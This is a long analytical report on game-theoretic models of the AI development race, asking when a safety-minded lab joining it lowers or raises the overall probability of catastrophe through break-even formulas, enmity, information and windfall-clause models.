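# Does a careful AI lab make the race safer by joining it? Break-even models of safety margin and acceleration

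## What must balance when a careful lab joins the race

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that surpass human experts in every field. Many researchers, including some at those companies, think such systems could cause a disaster that would strike everyone at once, such as people losing control over AI. If the danger depends on how careful the winner of the race is, a group that believes it is more careful than the existing developers has a reason to join them. A 2023 essay in Time described the underlying worry that if a safer lab holds back, a more reckless one may end up deciding the future. Anthropic began with an argument of this kind.

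A new lab also recruits researchers, attracts investment and releases products, any of which can make dangerous systems arrive sooner. Rivals under pressure may spend less time on safety. So a lab can be safer than all of its rivals and still make the world more dangerous by joining them. Researchers have built explicit models of this trade-off since 2013. Their inputs are mostly guesses, and the models are useful mainly for finding out which guesses determine the answer.

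Labs already in the race face a similar choice whenever they decide how fast to go. They can race, developing at full speed, or pace, deliberately developing more slowly so that safety work can keep up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts how Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in favor of developing tools for pacing. The obstacle is that each firm may reason, as in the argument for joining, that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

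### Expected value, equilibrium, enmity and hazard

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a small game in which two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, at a cost of one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, in which both players lose ten units. If there is no catastrophe, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. Building alone therefore costs one unit and is equally likely to lose or gain ten, so its expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is −1. When nobody builds, both get 0, so nobody wants to be the only builder. But if one player builds, the other loses ten units by holding back, whether to the catastrophe or to the builder. Building too is better, with an expected value of −6, because it costs one unit and carries a 50% chance of losing ten.

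An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria, one where both players hold back and one where both build, and both players prefer the first. When a model has racing as its equilibrium, that means only that no lab gains by slowing down on its own. All the labs may still be worse off than if they had all slowed down.

How hard a team tries to win depends partly on how much it would mind losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early mathematical model of an AI race, represents this with a parameter called enmity, *e*. A team values its own safe success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who succeeds as long as someone does so safely, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a catastrophe.

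Hazard is the rate per month at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Adding up the hazard over time gives a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), which is less than *H*. The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Adding 0.01 to the cumulative hazard raises the probability by about 0.9 percentage points when the probability is 11%, but by only a quarter of a point when it is 75%, because catastrophe would already occur in most futures without the extra hazard.

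### A break-even formula

The accounting that follows is this report's own, and deliberately crude. Suppose that one decisive AI system settles the matter: whoever builds it either causes a catastrophe or does not. Without the newcomer, one of the rivals builds it, and the probability of catastrophe is *r*. Five more quantities describe what changes when the careful lab joins:

- the winning chance, *w*: the probability that the careful lab is the one that builds the decisive system;
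- the safety margin, *m*: the rivals' probability of causing catastrophe if they win, minus the careful lab's, in percentage points;
- the acceleration, *a*: the number of months by which the newcomer brings forward the arrival of decisive AI;
- the cost of a lost month, *v*: the percentage points of catastrophe probability that everyone's arriving one month earlier adds;
- the corner-cutting response, *k*: the percentage points of risk that rivals add by lowering their own safety because the newcomer is there.

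If the careful lab wins, the risk is *r* − *m*, plus *v·a* for the lost months. If a rival wins, the risk is *r* + *k*, again plus *v·a*. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

total risk = *w*(*r* − *m* + *v·a*) + (1 − *w*)(*r* + *k* + *v·a*) = *r* + *v·a* + (1 − *w*)*k* − *w·m*.

The newcomer has therefore changed the risk by *v·a* + (1 − *w*)*k* − *w·m*. Setting this to zero and solving for *m* gives the break-even margin, the safety margin at which joining leaves the total probability of catastrophe unchanged:

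break-even margin = (*v·a* + (1 − *w*)*k*) / *w*.

Suppose a lab has a 25% chance of winning, and its entry brings decisive AI forward by three months. Each lost month adds 1 point of risk, or 3 points in all. Rivals respond by cutting corners, which adds 2 points in the 75% of cases where a rival wins, or 1.5 points on average. Dividing the combined 4.5 points by the lab's 25% chance of winning gives a break-even safety margin of 18 points. If the acceleration is six months instead of three, the added risk is 7.5 points and the margin must be 30.

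Dividing by *w* has the largest effect on the break-even margin, because the world loses the months whoever wins, while the careful lab's safety helps only if that lab wins. If the lab has a 25% chance of winning, each extra month of acceleration adds four points to the margin it needs. The table gives the break-even margin in points for other cases, with *v* at 1 point and *k* at 2.

| Winning chance | No acceleration | 3 months | 6 months |
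|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 48 | 78 |
| 25% | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 14 |

Several of these margins may be impossible to reach. A lab cannot be safer than perfectly safe, so *m* cannot exceed *r*. If the rivals' risk is 20 points, the most that a newcomer with a 25% winning chance can take off the total is 5 points. Corner-cutting uses up 1.5 of them. That leaves 3.5, so even a perfectly safe newcomer makes things worse if it costs the world more than 3.5 months. (This assumes that haste harms the newcomer's own safety too. If it does not, the lost months matter only when a rival wins, and the limit rises to about 4.7 months.)

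If the rivals' risk were 50 points, the same newcomer could speed up the race by 11 months before joining did more harm than good. Pessimism about the rivals thus seems to favor joining, but that depends on why their risk is high. A careful lab can have a large margin if the rivals are careless, but if nobody knows how to make such systems safe, *r* is large and *m* is small. AI Impacts makes this point about racing in general, arguing that a victory for more safety-minded designers is futile if they have no way to make the system safe enough to survive.

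### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *w* and *m* as separate inputs, but a lab cannot choose them independently. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so more caution lowers a team's chance of winning. If the lab in the example has a margin of 20 points, joining lowers the total risk by half a point. If it then takes more precautions that raise its margin to 24 points but cut its chance of winning to 18%, joining raises the total risk by about 0.3 points, even though the lab itself is safer.

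Rivals may also slow down when a careful lab joins, the opposite of what the formula's name for *k* suggests. The evidence on adding competitors is mixed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed and raises the risk. An earlier model, in *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), found that additional players reduce recklessness and that the main danger comes from having at least two competitors at all. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the 2026 model implies that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down as well. That would make *k* negative. With *k* at −2 instead of 2, the break-even margin in the three-month example falls from 18 points to 6. The slowdown may be limited,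 however. When one of three established labs in Gan's calibrated model cuts its research from 50% of its computing power to almost nothing, the other two only go down to 35%.

A careful lab can also help without winning, if its rivals use its safety research. AI Impacts gives an example in which a player who puts everything into safety loses all chance of being first, while half of its safety work carries over to its opponent. Investing fully in safety is still that player's best choice, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. In the formula this would again make *k* negative, which could justify joining even if *w* is zero. But the lab may not have needed to join the race to do that research. The formula compares joining with doing nothing, and a group of capable safety researchers usually has other options.

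The harm from losing a month also varies with how fast the labs are already moving. In some of Gan's cases, losing a month reduces risk, because a dangerous system is already in use, researchers learn little from the extra time, and a longer wait mostly means longer exposure. The number of lost months is also hard to estimate, because a product that comes out six months early does not necessarily bring decisive AI forward by six months. The effect could be much smaller, or larger if the product sets off a wave of investment.

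The break-even margin above also assumes that only the winner's safety counts. *Information Hazards in AI Races* considers races in which the eventual loser's conduct also affects safety, and finds that the race becomes more dangerous as that effect grows. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can start at any lab, even one that is behind. In that case, a newcomer adds risk even when it loses, so the break-even margin is too low.

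Finally, the lab has to estimate its own margin. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people there "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves." Coxon disagreed, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). An outsider would find it hard to settle this dispute because the margin depends on what each lab would do with a system that does not yet exist. If several labs each believe they are the safest, at most one is right. Among groups that consider joining, those that overrate their own care are the most likely to go ahead. In the three-month example, a lab that puts its margin at 25 points expects to lower the total risk by 1.75 points, but if its true margin is 12 points, it raises the risk by 1.5 points.

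### Better for whom?

So far the test has been whether joining lowers the total probability of catastrophe. In most models, though, labs decide by their own payoff, which can rise even when joining makes catastrophe more likely. Another of this report's own calculations keeps the figures from the three-month example, with the rivals' risk at 20%, but makes the newcomer no safer than anyone else and gives it an enmity of 0.5. If it stays out, it has an 80% chance of seeing a rival succeed safely, which it values at 0.5, so its expected payoff is 0.40. If it joins, it wins a quarter of the time and then succeeds safely with probability 77%, which adds 0.19 to its payoff. A rival wins the other three quarters of the time and succeeds safely with probability 75%, which adds 0.28 at half value. Joining therefore raises the lab's payoff to 0.47, but it also raises the total probability of catastrophe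 from 20% to 24.5%. With these numbers, joining increases the lab's payoff whenever its enmity is above about 0.19.

The same preference affects how a lab behaves after it joins the race. The post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* derives a condition for when a team, judged by its own values, should move money from safety to capabilities. The percentage fall in its chance of a safe outcome, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, must be smaller than the fraction of value it expects to lose if its rival wins. A team that expects to lose a fifth of the value should accept a 1% fall in its chance of a safe outcome only if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than 5%.

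Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a market with many firms, each may race even for a prize it expects to be worth less than nothing. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so, as Dziuda told UChicago News, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

A second measure is the labs' joint payoff, the sum of what all of them get. In Gan's model, a lab that speeds up improves its own odds of winning a commercial prize only by worsening the other labs' odds, so this shift in odds doesn't raise the joint payoff. Each of *N* labs also counts only one *N*th of the hazard that its speed adds, whereas the joint payoff includes all of it. Labs that maximized their joint payoff would therefore go much more slowly. The joint payoff still excludes everyone without a stake in a lab, including customers who benefit from better AI and the public that would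 suffer a catastrophe.

The third yardstick, everyone's welfare, includes these people. It is broader than the total probability of catastrophe because it also counts the good that AI might do by arriving sooner. Someone who expects great medical advances from AI might accept a slightly higher risk to get them sooner, but the break-even formula has no term for the benefit of earlier arrival.

Models of the race differ in which of these yardsticks they use. In the 2013 model, teams maximize their own payoffs, and Armstrong and colleagues then calculate the resulting total probability of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh use each firm's own profit and count catastrophe only as the loss of future profits; they note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took wider losses into account. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post about whether two rivals could agree to stop,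 also uses each side's own payoff. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict what firms will do from the firms' payoffs, but judge policies, including a cautious public entrant, by welfare. Gan compares labs that pursue their own payoffs with a rule that maximizes the joint payoff. In the experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, people weigh a private reward against a private risk, so their choices are evidence about the first yardstick only. Estimates of the effect of losing a month, or of what a careful leader can do with a lead, directly concern the probability of catastrophe, as does Anthropic's case for joining the race.

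## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model: number of teams, enmity and safety

The break-even formula requires two figures, which are how much safety the rivals give up when a newcomer appears and how likely the newcomer is to win. The model that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013 can supply both, because every team in it chooses how careful to be based on what the others will do.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − *s*.

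Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ determines how much talent and resources count compared with recklessness. When μ is 5, a strong team can choose total safety and still beat a weak team that takes no precautions. When μ is below 1, a team with no ability that takes no precautions can beat the most capable team if that team chooses total safety.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

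In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose every team has settled on the same safety level *s*, so that each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is the chance that it would otherwise have lost by less than ε. A win is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra win gains it *es*. On the other hand, the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams are in equilibrium when the gain and the cost are equal:

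*es*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the probability of catastrophe is 1 − μ/(*en*). With μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, a race between two teams is completely safe, but the risk of catastrophe is 33% with three teams, 50% with four and 80% with ten. Raising enmity to 1 increases the risk with four teams to 75%.

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins. With more teams, each one wins less often, so carelessness is less likely to hurt it, while a slightly higher score helps it as much as before. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. In the example with an enmity of 0.5, a merger that reduced four teams to three would cut the risk by 17 percentage points.

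### What changes when teams learn their positions

In the second version, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability *x* is the strongest with probability (*x*/μ)^(*n*−1). Weighing a slightly better chance of winning against the added danger, as before, gives

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams are more careful. A weak team knows that it will probably lose, so cutting corners costs it little, and its recklessness pushes the teams above it to cut corners as well.

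In the third version, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the outcome depends on the leader's lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up has no reason to overtake if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ, which means *s* is at most Δ/*e*. So the leader can keep its safety as high as its lead divided by enmity without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.4, and the probability of catastrophe is 60%.

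In that calculation, *e* is the runner-up's enmity, so even a leader with complete goodwill toward its rivals gets no extra room for caution from it. If the leader insists on more safety than Δ/*e*, the runner-up can win by choosing less safety than the leader.

The total probability of catastrophe is the average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table applies the paper's formulas to four teams; the choice of cases and the arithmetic are this report's own.

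| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 5 | 0% | 1% | 18% |
| *e* = 1, μ = 5 | 0% | 8% | 33% |

The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how much capability matters, which μ measures. When teams know only their own, a strong team doesn't cut corners on safety, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. As μ grows, the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^*n*. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if another strong team is close behind, and the chance of a close second shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ.

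The same reasoning explains the one case in which extra teams lower the risk, which is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Adding teams then makes it less likely that all of them are weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. With μ at 1, the same change raises it from 56% to 72%. The effect reverses at a μ of about 3.8, where the risk is about 5% with either two or five teams, so extra teams help only when the race is already fairly safe.

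### A careful lab joins

All the teams in the 2013 model choose their safety by the same rule, so none is a careful newcomer. This report's own calculation below adds one to the version in which nobody knows anyone's capability, with μ set to 1. The *n* incumbents have safety *s*, and the newcomer draws its capability from the same range as theirs but commits to a safety level of *s* + *m*. Here *m* is the newcomer's margin over the incumbents' safety after they have reacted to its entry, whereas the break-even formula used their safety before it entered.

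Because the newcomer gives up *m* more points of score than the others, it wins only if its capability exceeds the best incumbent's by more than *m*. The probability of that is

*w* = (1 − *m*)^(*n*+1)/(*n* + 1).

The incumbents share the remaining probability, so each wins with probability (1 − *w*)/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. It takes part of this, *A*ε, from the newcomer, where *A* = (1 − *m*)^*n*/*n*, and the rest from other incumbents. Taking a win from another incumbent is worth *es*, as before. Taking one from the newcomer is worth less, *es* − (1 − *e*)*m*, because the newcomer would have been safer. Setting the average gain equal to the cost gives

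*es* − *A*(1 − *e*)*m* = (1 − *w*)/*n*, so *s* = [(1 − *w*)/*n* + *A*(1 − *e*)*m*]/*e*.

The probability of a safe outcome is *s* + *w·m*. With four incumbents and an enmity of 0.5, the probability of catastrophe is 50% if the newcomer stays out. The results if it joins are as follows.

| Safety margin | Newcomer's winning chance | Incumbents' safety | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
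| 10 points | 11.8% | 45.7% | 53.1% |
| 20 points | 6.6% | 48.8% | 49.9% |
| 35 points | 2.3% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| 45 points | 1.0% | 50.5% | 49.0% |

A fifth team that is no more careful than the other four raises the risk by ten points. To break even, the newcomer needs a safety margin of about 20 points. At that margin, its chance of winning falls from 20% to under 7%, because it can win only with a large advantage in capability, which is rare in a field of five.

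The newcomer lowers the risk most, by 1.2 points, with a safety margin of about 35 points. Two thirds of that reduction comes from the few races it wins. The rest comes from the incumbents, who are slightly more careful than before it joined because losing to a very safe lab is not so bad. Beyond 35 points, the newcomer wins so rarely that further caution does more harm than good.

The calculation so far leaves out acceleration. If the newcomer's entry adds more than 1.2 points of risk by bringing decisive AI forward, no safety margin can make up for it. At the earlier example's rate of 1 point per lost month, that threshold is about five weeks.

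Greater enmity makes joining even harder to justify. When *e* is 1, the incumbents do not care how safe the newcomer is, and the term with *A* drops out. The total probability of a safe outcome is then 1/*n* + *w*(*m* − 1/*n*), so with four incumbents the break-even margin is exactly 25 points. The incumbents' safety started at 25%, so the newcomer has to be about twice as safe as they are. The largest possible gain is 0.24 points, which one week of acceleration would cancel.

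These results also require the newcomer to commit to a safety margin in advance. Suppose instead that it chooses its margin at the same time as everyone else and cares only about avoiding catastrophe. Taking the incumbents' behavior as given, it picks the margin that maximizes *w·m*, which is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 17 points with four incumbents. This is below the break-even margin, and the probability of catastrophe is 50.7%, slightly higher than if the newcomer had stayed out. To do better, it would have to convince its rivals beforehand that it will be more cautious than it will later want to be.

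The answer also depends on the number of incumbents. The next table, also calculated for this report, keeps enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1. The last column gives the lowest probability of catastrophe a newcomer can achieve by joining, across all the safety margins it could commit to.

| Incumbents | Catastrophe without newcomer | With an equally careful newcomer | Break-even margin | Lowest possible with newcomer |
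|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | none | 12.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 24 points | 31.7% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20 points | 48.8% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 9 points | 79.8% |

With two incumbents the race is completely safe, and adding even a perfectly safe third lab makes it less safe, because the incumbents cut corners to stay ahead. With ten incumbents the race is already reckless, and a new lab needs a safety margin of only 9 points to join without doing harm, but joining achieves very little.

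All of this assumes that the newcomer is an additional team. The original hope was that it would take the place of someone worse. Suppose the careful lab does replace one of the four, perhaps by buying it or by attracting the staff and investors that would have kept it going. With a safety margin of 10 points, the probability of catastrophe falls from 50% to 40.2%, and with 20 points it falls to 34.7%. Much of the improvement comes from the three remaining labs, which become more careful because they face a less threatening opponent. In this model, whether the careful lab replaces a team or adds one matters far more than a few points of safety margin.

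### How much rivals mind losing

The incumbents in these calculations dislike losing to the newcomer as much as they dislike losing to each other. They might not. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmities as a possible refinement, and it is easy to add one. Let *f* be the incumbents' enmity toward the newcomer, while *e* remains their enmity toward each other. The same balancing of gain and cost gives

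*s* = [(1 − *w*)/*n* + *A*(1 − *f*)*m*]/[(1 − *A*)*e* + *Af*].

With four incumbents, *e* at 0.5 and *f* at 0, even a newcomer with no safety margin lowers the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 46.7%. A newcomer with a margin of 15 points lowers it to 41.8%. If *f* is 1, no margin is enough to break even. These figures are again this report's own. A lab that joins the race to make it safer may therefore reduce the risk more by persuading its rivals that its success would be tolerable than by adding another ten points to its safety margin.

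Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a way to lower enmity among all the teams at once. Under a windfall clause, an earlier proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, AI developers promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. In the extended model the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. Firms value the donated part less than money of their own, and a "donation enmity" *g* measures how much less. It runs from 0, when a donation is as good as keeping the money, to 1, when it is worth nothing to the firm. The clause reduces the enmity that governs the firms' choices from *e* to

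*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*g*).

Suppose that four firms with an enmity of 0.5 pledge half the prize, and that their donation enmity is 0.2. Their effective enmity falls to 0.28. By this report's own calculation from the 2013 formula, with μ at 1, the pledge raises safety from 0.5 to 0.9 and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 10% when nobody knows who is ahead. When all capabilities are public, the probability of catastrophe falls from 61% to 42%. A careful newcomer could reduce it by 1.2 percentage points at best.

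The firms gain from the clause too. In one of Bova and colleagues' cases, with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 2, firms are better off pledging the whole prize if their donation enmity is below about 0.4. They will accept less attractive donations when the race is more dangerous, because they gain more from making it safe. Firms usually don't want to withdraw after learning who is ahead, even if they are the leader. However, a leader that could be totally safe without the clause gains nothing from it.

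The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and a company that has just built the most powerful technology in the world may be able to ignore the contract. The large benefit also depends on how strongly safety responds to enmity in the 2013 model, where a modest reduction in how much teams mind losing can turn a reckless winner into a safe one. The prize is harder to share if companies race partly for prestige or governments race for military power.

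### Luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. The probability that a state wins depends on its lead in score and on a number that they call decisiveness, *d*:

probability of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−*d* × lead)).

When *d* is 0, every team is equally likely to win, and as *d* grows, the model approaches the 2013 one. For a careful lab, *d* determines how much caution lowers its chance of winning. If the lab is as capable as its only rival but 20 points safer, its lead is −0.2, and the formula gives it a 45% chance of winning when *d* is 1 but only 12% when *d* is 10. The newcomer calculation therefore penalizes caution heavily partly because it assumes that luck plays no role once capabilities are set.

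Luck also makes everyone more careful, since an advantage gained by giving up safety may not decide the race. It changes the effect of information too, though Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it is still safest for states not to know even their own capability. Publishing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, publishing becomes the more dangerous option at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, it is safer because the benefit of showing weak states that they have no hope of catching up outweighs the danger of showing close rivals how close they are.

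They also let the loser's precautions count. Suppose the winner's safety makes up a share *q* of overall safety and the loser's makes up the rest. When no team knows any capabilities, including its own, equilibrium safety is multiplied by *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*). With equal shares and an enmity of 0.5, safety falls by a quarter, provided it was already below its maximum. Each team takes fewer precautions because it gets only part of their benefit.

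Emery-Xu and colleagues use the history of the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily on speed and went ahead with its first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States was also at war by 1942, which would explain the hurry without any change in decisiveness.

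In this model, budgets are fixed and both states are in the race from the start. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest letting states decide whether to take part, and point out that most countries have never had a nuclear weapons program.

### Races with more than one move

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states choose repeatedly as their knowledge grows. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. Deploying its most powerful version makes it more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a catastrophe, than deploying an older version that it understands better. There are three levels of knowledge, and a state that reaches the highest can deploy without risk. Each state has the same fixed chance of moving up a level in each period.

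In the 2013 model with public capabilities, the race is most dangerous when the leaders are close together. When states can wait, a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one. A state that has fallen behind but still has a reasonable chance of winning may gamble on a technology it does not understand if enmity is high. Once it catches up, it can compete with a safer technology. If enmity is moderate, or the state is too far behind to have much hope of winning, it waits, and catching up then makes the race more dangerous.

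A careful newcomer that starts behind and has little enmity would wait. But if it takes the lead, it could make the race more dangerous by turning the former leaders into capable laggards, the group most tempted to gamble. Stafford and colleagues also report that their main results hold with more than two states, and that in some intermediate cases the safest arrangement is two leaders and one laggard. So the effect of entry depends on where the newcomer ends up, not just on the number of teams.

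Stafford and colleagues also cast some doubt on whether a careful lab can always help by sharing its safety research. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, they vary the probability that a state's most powerful version causes a catastrophe each time the state deploys it. Above about 20%, the states never use that version until they have fully mastered the technology. Between 17% and 20%, they use it only if they are tied, and below 17% they always use it. Research that lowered the danger from 21% to 16% would therefore lead states to deploy a version they had been avoiding, and the overall risk would rise. This happens less often at high enmity, because the states would deploy the dangerous version anyway, so any improvement in its safety lowers the overall risk.

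Rivals may also misjudge each other. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a 2021 version of the same work found that a team that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk. The 2022 draft rules out this mistake because each state in its model sees exactly how much the other knows.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give the missile race of the 1950s as an example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A new lab that exaggerates its progress to attract investors could frighten its rivals in the same way. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 of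 these missiles by 1965, so the misjudgment can explain only the early part of the buildup.

### Different teams and a missing clock

The incumbents in the 2013 model are interchangeable, and the newcomer in the calculation above differs from them only in its caution. The calculation assumes that the newcomer keeps its safety margin whatever they do. Emery-Xu and colleagues model states that differ in how bad they think a catastrophe would be, and assume that democracies generally think it would be worse than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. By the same logic, a careful lab's margin may shrink as it competes with careless ones, so its margin before joining may overstate its margin in the race.

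Differences in safety can also strengthen the motive to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model, first assumes that all players learn about safety at the same rate. A preliminary extension lets them invest different amounts in safety research, so some become safer than others. This creates what the paper calls a "Saviour's Trap," in which a player values winning the race more because it believes it is the safer one.

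The 2013 model does not include time, so adding a fifth team cannot make AI arrive sooner, and nobody learns anything by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh model a race over time between two firms, which choose their speed at every moment, so a lead can grow or shrink. A catastrophe becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. In a version where the hazard increases in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can be an equilibrium even when the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms could develop AI.

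In the 2013 model, a new team also brings its own talent and money and takes nothing from the others. Real labs hire from each other and buy the same chips. A newcomer that drew its staff from a reckless rival would come closer to replacing a team than to adding one, and in the calculation above, replacing a team gave a large gain while adding one gave almost none. The newcomer could also drive up the price of researchers and computing power for everyone. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide such scarce resources between speed and safety.

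## Models with two rivals: when it pays to join despite a shared catastrophe

Every team in the 2013 model is in the race from the start. Two-player models omit most of that model's detail but let a player stay out, so they can show when a lab gains by joining a race that may end in catastrophe for everyone.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the description is right, an agreement to hold back needs enforcement to last, because each side would break it even if it trusted the other to keep it.

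*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this is true only when the risk is low. Its model gives a player *W* for winning the race safely, *L* for losing to a rival's safe AI and *D* for a catastrophe, where *L* and *D* are negative. If nobody builds, both players get 0. Whoever wins causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The winner's gain from a safe win equals the loser's loss, so *L* = −*W*.

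A player who builds alone can expect (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*. This is worse than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint if

*p* > *W*/(*W* − *D*).

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The table shows a player's expected payoff when *W* is 1 and *D* is −9, for one risk below the 10% threshold and one above it.

| What the two players do | Risk of 5% | Risk of 20% |
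|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| The player builds alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 5% and a stag hunt at 20%. The stag hunt is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a rabbit alone. Like AI Impacts' small game, the game at 20% has two equilibria, one in which both players hold back and one in which both build.

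The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the probability of catastrophe is "well north of 50%." A country can build nuclear weapons without using them and can retaliate if attacked. But making AI and firing it are the same action, Ash wrote, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. In the model, though, the threshold is 50% only if a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. The threshold doesn't depend on *L*, so fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

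Fear of losing does affect how much the players must trust each other. At a risk of 20%, building leaves a player 1.0 worse off than holding back if its rival holds back, and 0.8 better off if its rival builds. By this report's calculation, it should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same (0.8/1.8). If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required likelihood rises to 62%. At a risk of 12%, just above the threshold, it is 81% even with the original payoffs.

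One commenter on the post objected that winning might be as good as a catastrophe would be bad, since the winner could shape the whole future. The commenter added that a decision-maker might also hope to escape death from aging. Someone with those values would prefer restraint only at a much higher risk.

If the rival is already building, the threshold no longer matters. Joining changes a player's expected payoff by

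(1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2,

which is positive at any risk below 100%. *D* has dropped out, because the player faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it joins or not. At a risk of 20%, joining improves its payoff from −2.6 to −1.8. So a lab that regards the race as very dangerous, and would much prefer that nobody ran it, still does better by joining.

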